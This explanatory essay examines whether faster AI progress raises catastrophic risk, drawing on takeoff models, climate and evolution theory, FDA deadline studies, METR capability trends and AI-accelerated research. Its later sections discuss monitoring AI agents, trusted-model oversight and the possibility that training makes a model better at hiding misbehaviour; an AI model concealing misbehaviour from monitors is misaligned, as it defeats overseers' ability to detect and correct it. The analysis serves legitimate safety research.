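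Some other assumptions favour delay. In the main scenario, everything people learn from early models stays useful for much stronger ones, and learn-then-replay works even if safety research is 31% less productive than Gan assumes. If half of that knowledge is no longer useful by the end of the climb, safety research must be 7% more productive than Gan assumes for learn-then-replay to work. Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys its regulator and that the regulator can tell safety research from capability research, which Gan concedes is hard in practice. The assumption that the danger ends with the climb favours delay less clearly, because knowledge gained late in the climb would be more useful if the danger continued afterwards.

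If safety research is unproductive enough, even a limit on danger can make catastrophe more likely. When safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, a laboratory that slows down just enough to stay under the limit falls 52 months behind. Its chance of catastrophe is 20 percentage points higher than at full speed (with hazards rescaled to keep the full-speed risk at 75%), because a modest monthly hazard adds up over the extra months.

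### Pauses without safety research, and late pauses

In Gan's scenario, a pause in which customers get all the computing power still produces some safety knowledge, because people keep learning from the models in use, though at half the usual rate. A 12-month pause of this kind, started at the best moment, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 12 percentage points. If the freed research capacity is moved into safety, the same pause lowers it by 55 points.

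If people learn nothing and computing power doesn't grow, a pause only adds exposure. In the earlier example, a year's pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points only because computing power keeps growing. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster climb afterwards reduces it by 0.201. The same pause raises the risk by 7.7 points if it starts in month 15.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also weighs the safety gained by waiting against the danger of waiting, but it counts another harm from delay, which is that some people now alive will die before any benefits arrive. His advice to pause late, when stronger models can make safety research more productive, seems to conflict with Gan's preference for learning first.

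Gan tests this by moving a 12-month pause to different points in the climb in capability. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of early knowledge loses its value, the best time moves to month 2. It moves much later, to month 9, only if both are true. In that case, pausing at month 9 lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for pausing at the start. So in Gan's scenario, having a safety pause matters much more than its exact date, provided it comes before the last few months. Bostrom's case for a late pause would be stronger if very little of what people learn from today's models applied to superintelligence.

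### Safety research at the customers' expense

A laboratory can also do more safety research without slowing capability progress. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking the computing power for this research from customers with taking it from capability research. If it comes from customers, every capability still arrives on its original date, so any fall in risk is not due to slower progress.

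In the main comparison, customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the climb, or about two months' worth. If the laboratory spreads the loss evenly, safety research's share of computing power rises from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Acting early lowers the risk further. In the best version Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and drops back to 5% by the middle of the capability range. The risk then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the full-speed risk is 25%. Early safety research takes less service from customers, because computing power is still scarce and the models are less useful, and it helps against almost all the danger of the climb.

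At this budget, also letting the laboratory slow its capability research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. Slowing down reduces the risk more when society is willing to give up more. With a budget six times as large, customer-funded safety research alone leaves a 30% risk, while combining it with a slowdown leaves 21% and delays no capability by more than three months. This assumes customers could use all the computing power freed at the end of the climb.

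However, each unit of computing power taken from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than a unit taken from customers, because slower capability growth gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each level is reached. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, because the additional exposure then outweighs the additional learning.

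The argument against slowing capability research is that customers would wait longer for better models and for the computing power that this research will eventually release. If customers could use most of that computing power, Gan finds it better to take the computing power for safety from them now. Capability research should give up some too if they couldn't, or if it uses more than about 64% of computing power to begin with. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, which would favour slowing capability research. But that figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

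### Why competing laboratories wait less

A laboratory with rivals may refuse a delay that would make everyone safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same takeoff model to three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. In the model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the business of all three, and a laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize.

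If a single rule set the pace for all three laboratories to maximise their joint payoff, the rule would add another month of delay whenever that month removed at least 0.0025 of cumulative hazard, which is the cost of receiving profits a month later. A laboratory choosing for itself would delay only if the month removed at least 0.083, or 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds and because delay lowers its chance of winning.

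| Conditions | Length of climb | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Gan set the importance of arriving early so that the laboratories would race at the 18-month pace, so that figure is not a prediction. The joint payoff leaves out customers' benefits and any harm to people outside the companies, so 69 months is not the best pace for society either. The difference between the first and last rows still shows how companies could all prefer a slower climb while none has an incentive to choose it alone.

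The result again depends on learning. When Gan sets the productivity of safety research to zero, a month of delay adds danger at every pace, and neither the racing laboratories nor a common rule would slow progress. More productive safety research can also lead laboratories to move faster. If it were 25% more productive, the risk at the original pace would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories would race faster, putting 61% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

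### Learning whether a technology is dangerous

Time can also be valuable if people use it to learn how dangerous AI is, even if AI becomes no safer. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo model an irreversible technology that is either beneficial or harmful at every scale, though nobody knows which at first. People can learn by doing, as a firm develops or deploys more of the technology, which risks permanent harm, or by waiting, as effects emerge or researchers study what already exists, which postpones the benefits.

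Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring society a gain of 100 or a loss of 100, and waiting a year would reveal which but reduce the gain to 90. Going ahead at once is worth nothing on average. Waiting is worth 45, because society then goes ahead only if the technology would bring a gain. A firm that receives the whole gain but bears only 5% of the loss would not wait, because going ahead at once is worth 47.5 to it and waiting is worth only 45. If people could learn only by using the technology, waiting would reveal nothing, and society would do better to start by using it on a small scale.

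Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's scale at each date that the regulator adjusts as news arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information. Their first theorem is that no other system of taxes and limits offers a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how much of the harm it ignores. The proof relies on the firm knowing at least as much as the regulator and being more willing to take risks. Such a firm would stop below the cap only for a reason that society would share, and the cap prevents it from going further.

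The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one among policies with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. A regulator who had promised some other policy could be tempted to rewrite it once the firm had acted, and a firm that expected this could change its behaviour to influence the new rules.

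Neither theorem gives a number for the limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that AI may still be some way from warranting any policy action. They don't assume that fast change is harmful in itself. In their model, harm depends on the scale reached and on whether the technology is bad, so someone who accepts the level-only view of harm could still want to limit speed while the facts are uncertain. Their limit caps the total scale at each date, not the size of each step. A firm that held back for a year could therefore jump to the cap in one move, so the limit would be a poor safeguard if large steps are dangerous in themselves.

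They add that their results still hold if changes such as safety research or new laws can turn a bad technology into a good one over time, and harms are harder to fix at larger scales. In that case, waiting provides protection as well as information.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly many sectors of an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI when society learns about its risks over time. They find that adoption should be gradual and convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. The published version also reports that if the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement calls for slower adoption, because the damage people would suffer if the technology proved harmful also grows faster.

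That result separates how fast models improve from how fast they are put to use. A government could let laboratories improve their models quickly and still have good reason to keep those models out of hospitals or power grids for longer. But the case for waiting depends on people learning while they wait. Gan cites work by the economist Joshua Gans in which people learn from adoption itself, which generally favours adopting faster. Slower adoption also does not reduce dangers that arise inside a laboratory before anyone else uses the model.

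## Evidence from other fields that the rate of change can cause failure

In the models of AI development above, any harm from speed results from the models' assumptions. Research on the climate, evolution and drug regulation offers independent evidence on whether rapid change can cause failures that slower change would avoid.

### An equation in which only speed is dangerous

Climate scientists usually explain sudden shifts in one of two ways. Conditions may cross a threshold at which the old state stops being stable, or random fluctuations may knock the system out of a state that is still stable. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, describe a third, called rate-induced tipping. A stable state exists under all the conditions the system passes through, but that state moves too fast for the system to keep up.

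One of their simplest examples is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x+L)^2 - m,$$

where $x$ is the state of the system, $L$ is an outside condition and $m$ is a positive constant. For any fixed $L$, the system has two resting points. At $x = -L-\sqrt{m}$ it is stable, and returns after a small push. The other, $x = -L+\sqrt{m}$, is a point of no return, beyond which $x$ grows without limit. Raising $L$ moves both points down by the same amount and leaves the distance between them unchanged, so no value of $L$ is more dangerous than any other.

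Now let $L$ rise at a steady rate $r$. Substituting $y = x + L$, which measures the system's position relative to the moving points, gives

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{dx}{dt} + \frac{dL}{dt} = y^2 - m + r.$$

$y$ can stay constant only if $y^2 = m - r$. When $r$ is less than $m$, the system can follow the stable point at a constant distance. When $r$ is greater than $m$, no value of $y$ satisfies the equation, so $y$ always increases, and if $L$ keeps rising, the system runs away wherever it started.

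In the fixed-endpoint test, this equation gives different outcomes at different speeds. Suppose $m = 1$ and $L$ rises by 4 in total and then stops. At a speed of 0.5, the system lags a little and then settles back to its stable point. At a speed of 2, it has already passed the point of no return when the rise ends. $L$ passes through the same values in both cases, from start to endpoint.

A limited rise can safely exceed the critical rate for a while, because the system takes time to drift to the point of no return. In this example, the system survives speeds up to about 1.5. It also survives any rise of less than 2, even in a single jump, because that leaves it short of the point of no return. It could therefore survive a rise of any size if the rise came in small jumps with time to recover after each one. The critical rate is lower for a system that starts closer to the point of no return.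 If it starts three quarters of the way there from the stable point, Ashwin and colleagues' formula puts the critical rate at 0.75 instead of 1.

They also analyse a simpler system that corrects a fixed proportion of its lag per unit of time. Its lag settles at the speed of change multiplied by its correction time, and the system tips if that lag exceeds a tolerable distance. A system that corrects itself in six months can therefore withstand change twice as fast as one that needs a year can.

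For AI development to behave like the first equation, something such as safeguards would have to follow capability and lose the ability to catch up once it fell too far behind. This could happen to developers who use a trusted older model to check a newer one, if the older model could no longer understand what the newer one was doing. But a developer can stop development when its safeguards lag, whereas $L$ keeps rising whatever happens to $x$. The critical speed would also double if AI made safeguards respond twice as fast.

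The equation proves that speed alone can cause failure, but not that this is common. Ashwin and colleagues produce the same effect in a simple model of the Earth's energy balance. Their result shows that dangerous rates of change could exist in the climate, but they do not measure one.

### Populations that can't adapt fast enough

Biologists have a similar theory about extinction. In models that Lynch and Lande, and later Bürger and Lynch, developed in the 1990s, a trait such as body size has a best value for the current environment, and that value moves at a steady rate $k$. Individuals closer to the best value leave more offspring, so the population's average follows it with a lag. According to *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change*, Lynch and Lande found that this lag settles at $kV_S/V_G$, so doubling the rate of change doubles the lag. $V_G$ is the genetic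 variation in the trait, and $V_S$ is larger when being far from the best value reduces an individual's offspring less.

A larger lag means fewer surviving offspring. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* explains that at a "critical lag" the population only just replaces itself, and beyond it the population shrinks. A critical lag implies a critical rate of change, $k_c$. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* estimates it as

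$$k_c \sim \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+V_s}\sqrt{(V_s+\sigma_g^2)\,\ln\!\left[\frac{N_o\,\omega}{\sqrt{V_s+\sigma_g^2}}\right]}.$$

Here $\sigma_g^2$ is the genetic variance, and $N_o$ is the number of offspring per surviving parent. $V_s$ equals $\omega^2+\sigma_e^2$, where $\omega$ measures how wide a range of trait values does well and $\sigma_e^2$ is the non-genetic variance. The fraction at the front is the share of its lag the population can close in one generation, and the square root is proportional to the largest lag it can survive. As in Ashwin and colleagues' simpler system, the critical rate depends on how quickly the population corrects itself and how far behind it can safely fall.

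Correcting faster can help a population more than having larger reserves. With $\omega^2 = 9$, $\sigma_e^2 = 1$, $\sigma_g^2 = 0.5$ and two offspring per parent, the population closes about 5% of its lag each generation, and its critical rate is 0.12 units of the trait per generation. Doubling the genetic variance, which speeds up correction, almost doubles the critical rate to 0.23, while doubling the number of offspring, which adds reserves, raises it only to 0.18.

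Because the critical rate is per generation, a species with ten-year generations tolerates a tenth as much change per year as an otherwise identical species with one-year generations. *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation* uses an extended model that includes generation time and plasticity, the adjustments individuals make within their own lifetimes, such as birds laying eggs earlier in a warm spring.

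These models assume that the population could survive in any environment along the path if it had time to adapt, so the final environment does not itself cause extinction. Extinction also isn't immediate when change exceeds the critical rate. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* describes a "race" between adaptation and extinction after a sudden shift in the environment. A population can survive only if the shift is not too large and the population is large to begin with.

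The comparison with AI is weakest on foresight, because evolution responds only to conditions that have already arrived, while people can prepare for capabilities that don't exist yet, as the laboratory does in Gan's learn-then-replay plan. If people anticipate a danger correctly, they need not fall behind it, however fast AI advances. The biological result therefore applies best to dangers that people discover only when they encounter them.

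### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Evidence about human organisations is messier, because nobody can rerun a decision at a different speed. The closest thing to a test comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had no time limits for reviewing new drugs before 1992. A law passed that year let the agency collect fees from drug companies, and in return it promised to review nine in ten applications within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for most others. Congress cut the 12-month limit to 10 months in 1997.

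In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline later received a "black box" warning, for severe risks, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of drugs approved at other times. The FDA then checked their data and found mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, for approvals between 1993 and 2005. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's records. He released the raw data.

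After the correction, the ratio between the two groups was three, down from nearly five. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others, so reclassifying a few drugs would change the ratio a lot.

A larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), showed that the deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals of other drugs surged in month 12 while that was the deadline, and in month 10 after the deadline moved.

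They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

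Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers rushed the final stages, when the agency consults outside advisers and settles the wording of warning labels. FDA staff had complained about this in a 2003 government survey, and drugs reviewed under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee. But Carpenter and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and their comparison can't rule out unmeasured differences between the drugs.

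FDA researchers have continued to dispute the finding. In 2017, Schick and colleagues examined more than 200 drugs. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, they found that a drug's closeness to its deadline did not help predict later warnings or withdrawals. But the sample had only 11 withdrawals, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant change in the rate of black box warnings. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had criticised the 2008 study, co-wrote both papers.

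Begosh and colleagues' result doesn't necessarily contradict Carpenter's, because the two studies measured different things. Carpenter compared drugs by how close to the deadline the FDA approved them, not by how long the reviews took. A priority drug approved in month three had a quicker review than one approved in month six, yet belongs to the group with the better safety record. The FDA's drug centre also grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Both results would make sense if the extra staff made faster reviews safe on average, while rushing to finish still did harm.

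Regulators also seem to hurry when no formal deadline requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64% of drug approvals in their international sample came in December, more than double the average for the other months. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. Approvals in the United States also surged in the week before Thanksgiving, and drugs approved that week had more reported adverse effects there. European regulators, who have no Thanksgiving holiday, showed neither pattern that week.

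Cohen and colleagues checked whether drugs approved in December were harder cases and found them no more novel than others. They also checked whether companies timed risky applications to reach a busy regulator, but drugs whose submission dates implied a December decision did not have more adverse effects. Workload did seem to matter. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each US drug approved that month had about 10% more reports. This roughly matches the earlier example of a single team with a growing queue.

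Reports of adverse effects are a crude measure, partly because widely used drugs generate more of them. However, the US pattern remained after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for market size. They also point out that faster approval could benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

These studies hold the regulator and the type of drug roughly constant, but they don't compare a fast and a slow path to the same technology. They support the narrower claim that reviewers make worse decisions when a deadline forces them to finish. The result would carry over to AI if companies fixed launch dates before testing ended, had too few testers to handle the work, and penalised delay more reliably than mistakes. Mistakes are harder to penalise because a bad approval may take years to come to light.

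### The COVID-19 vaccines

Developers of COVID-19 vaccines worked much faster than drug companies normally do, mostly by doing things simultaneously. Scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine's genetic sequence on January 13, 2020. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that the first volunteer received it 63 days later. Americans outside the trials began receiving a COVID-19 vaccine on December 14. Earlier vaccines took much longer to reach the public, from four years for mumps to 28 for chickenpox, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*.

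The table draws mainly on *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), in which the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed the government programme that supported six of the vaccines.

| Step | Usual practice | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before human trials | Some ran alongside human trials |
| Small safety trials | Before large trials | Before large trials |
| Trial phases | Mostly one after another | Some companies combined or overlapped them |
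| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after trials | During trials |
| Large phase 3 trial | Before public use | Before public use |
| Safety follow-up before public use | At least six months | A median of at least two months |

Starting manufacture early did not expose anyone to an untested vaccine. If a trial had failed, the company or the government would have thrown the doses away and lost money. By the end of 2020, the US government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing the vaccines. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* says that companies applied for approval with more data on effectiveness than is typical for a vaccine.

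The shorter follow-up did reduce testing. Krause and Gruber (2020), two FDA officials, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that side effects plausibly linked to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months would allow time to see and assess them. They acknowledged a case for waiting longer, because some of the vaccines used technology that no licensed vaccine had used before. But waiting was also dangerous. The United States had recorded about 449,000 deaths from COVID-19 by February 5, 2021, so state risk was high.

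This rule set a minimum time, unlike the drug-review deadlines, which set a maximum. The trade publication FDAnews reported that the rule would almost certainly push any authorisation past the November 2020 presidential election, and that the agency also wanted safety data on "well over 3,000 vaccine recipients". In *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), FDA promised an open meeting of outside advisers before any authorisation. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the drug-review deadlines had left no time for this kind of step.

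A longer vaccine trial would not have revealed every danger. A trial with 3,000 recipients has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, but only a 3% chance if the side effect affects one in 100,000. If the rarer side effect begins within weeks, following the same 3,000 people for another year won't help detect it. The speed of the rollout then matters more than the length of the trial. Suppose regulators need 30 days of public use to notice the side effect. At a million vaccinations a day, 30 million people would receive the vaccine before the warning, compared with 3 million at a tenth of that pace.

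The FDA's "breakthrough therapy" programme also increased speed without measurable harm. It covers drugs whose early results suggest a major advance over existing treatments. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found that the programme shortened clinical development by 23% without affecting the drugs' later safety record. The study compared similar types of drugs before and after the programme began, according to NBER's *Speeding the Development and Approval of Breakthrough Drugs*. The study is a better test of speed than the vaccine programme, which had no slower version for comparison and benefited from exceptional funding and attention.

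AI developers could borrow the method by testing for several dangers at once and preparing safeguards before a model is finished. But the vaccine developers had advantages that AI developers may lack. Each vaccine stayed the same from its trials to public use, whereas an AI company may have a more capable model by the time it finishes testing the last one. Regulators also knew from long experience roughly how soon side effects appear, and an agency outside the companies could refuse approval. Finally, an AI model can do harm inside the company before its release, whereas stored vaccine doses harm nobody while a trial continues.

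## How fast capability and safety work have been moving

People who think risk depends only on the level of capability reached can accept that AI is advancing quickly and still deny that the pace adds danger, if safety research is speeding up too. Researchers have several measures of how fast capability is rising, but almost none of how fast safety is improving.

### The length of tasks that models can complete

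The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

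A two-hour horizon therefore measures how hard the work is, not how long a model can run unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so succeeding "half the time" does not mean having an even chance on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and completed the rest only on some attempts.

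In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks, while the best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. The table compares the November figure with estimates that METR (2026) published in January.

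| Period | Doubling time | Growth over a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024, older tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, newer tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 estimate | About 110 days | 10 times |

Progress is clearly faster than the seven-month trend. But METR had already found growth at least this fast for the period since 2024, so the November figure isn't evidence of a further acceleration this year. METR's two estimates for that period differ by 20 days, after it changed its set of tasks and retested fewer models, so small changes in the doubling time are weak evidence of a change in pace.

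The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor scales all the horizons equally, so it doesn't change their growth rate. A bias that grows with task difficulty would change it, and could arise if METR's most skilled people attempted the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check for such a bias.

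If the doubling time is constant, capability is rising at a constant speed when every doubling counts as an equal step, but accelerating when every additional hour does. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure settles which scale is right because, unlike the Celsius scale, none has units of constant size.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that this problem affects METR's trend in practice. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier gain between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of about an hour. If the doubling time has stayed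 the same since then, models have been improving faster, because each doubling now requires a larger increase in the difficulty of the tasks they can do.

### A second measure, and a possible recent acceleration

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic keeps its own version, which METR staff examined during eleven weeks at the company for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

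The result also depends on counting models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. The difference matters because people testing the models can catch up after a single jump, while a permanently faster pace keeps adding to their backlog.

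Both measures sped up by a similar factor, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is nearly twice as fast as one of seven, but they did so at different times. Time horizons sped up around 2024, whereas Anthropic's index sped up in late 2025, compared with a period in which time horizons were already growing fast. If time horizons had then sped up by a further 1.9 times, they would now be doubling in two months or less. One reason for the mismatch could be that METR's time-horizon trend covers only public models. A trend line fitted over several years would also blur a recent change.

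Epoch AI has found acceleration on three measures of capability that mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare against.

Outside such tests, progress looks slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI found in real work and 41 times what Google found. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. METR agrees that models do worse on messier tasks. The 3.6-month doubling is good evidence about well-specified work, but less so about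 other work.

### How much of the speed comes from AI

If AI tools are causing the acceleration, they might also speed up safety research, and each new model might speed up the development of the next.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the AI involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. No category reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Since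 the company's own models did the rating, the trend from February to August is probably more trustworthy than the exact percentage.

The share of work that AI leads isn't a measure of speed. If AI makes a fraction $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. A larger speed-up has to come partly from the work that people and Claude do together.

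METR estimated the speed-up more directly, from internal data and about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. If the contributions are additive, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

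Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the central estimate in its private report was just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

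OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes researchers using AI agents to write code faster and run more experiments. But OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind those measures of activity, since research has many other bottlenecks.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent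 gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts may be compatible. AI could help a laboratory finish models sooner and release them more often, in smaller steps, without making its index rise faster. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing more recent work. Still, the October finding is a reason not to infer a speed-up from the amount of code that AI writes. The evidence for a large effect of AI on the pace of research comes mainly from Anthropic.

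### Why safety work may speed up less

Capability researchers can often tell within hours whether a change has helped, by running a benchmark. Safety researchers often can't, because a model that misbehaves less after a change in training may have become safer or just better at hiding its misbehavior. For this reason, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety may be harder to speed up than capability, but it doesn't treat this as settled. If AI made attacks easier to forecast before it made weapons easier to build, for example, automation would leave people better protected at each level of danger.

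If AI can help with a larger share of capability research than of safety research, safety research could fall far behind. Suppose AI makes the work it can help with five times faster, and it can help with 80% of capability research but only 50% of safety research. By Amdahl's law, capability research then goes 2.8 times as fast and safety research 1.7 times as fast. The developer reaches each capability level having done 40% less safety research than it would have done without AI. It could make up the difference with two thirds more safety researchers, if it could find them and divide the work among them. If AI could help with 80% of both, both would speed up equally, and the developer would reach each capability level having done as much safety research as it would have done without AI.

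The companies hope for something closer to the second case. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher partly because it could work on alignment. Fortune (2026) reported that some people expect recursive self-improvement to produce a breakthrough in safety, while many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep pace. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying that whether alignment can be solved under full self-improvement is "something we are least certain about", because rare faults could build up from one model generation to the next.

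A little direct evidence suggests that models have better research judgement when their answers can eventually be checked against a benchmark, which favours capability research. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations, a central part of safety work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. One set of tests on current models can't show how long this difference will last, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

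### Computing power, judgement and calendar time

Some safety work, such as automated monitoring, is easy to scale up with more computing power. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and found that a real-time system had blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. A second system, which checks agents' work afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for review. If the agents did twice as much work, Anthropic could double the monitoring by running more copies of these systems.

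Human review doesn't grow in the same way. People review about 50 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, those with the highest priority. If the number of flags doubled and the reviewers' time didn't, they would see one in 4,000 instead of one in 2,000. Better monitors could make up for this by choosing more useful cases, but somebody would still have to check their choices.

Chan and colleagues describe the danger as an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight AI research needs and what it gets. Automation can narrow the gap by giving researchers more time and leaving detailed logs of what agents did. But it can also produce more code and experiments than people can follow, or leave staff without the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors, which would widen the gap. Researchers may also use the time they save to make models more capable.

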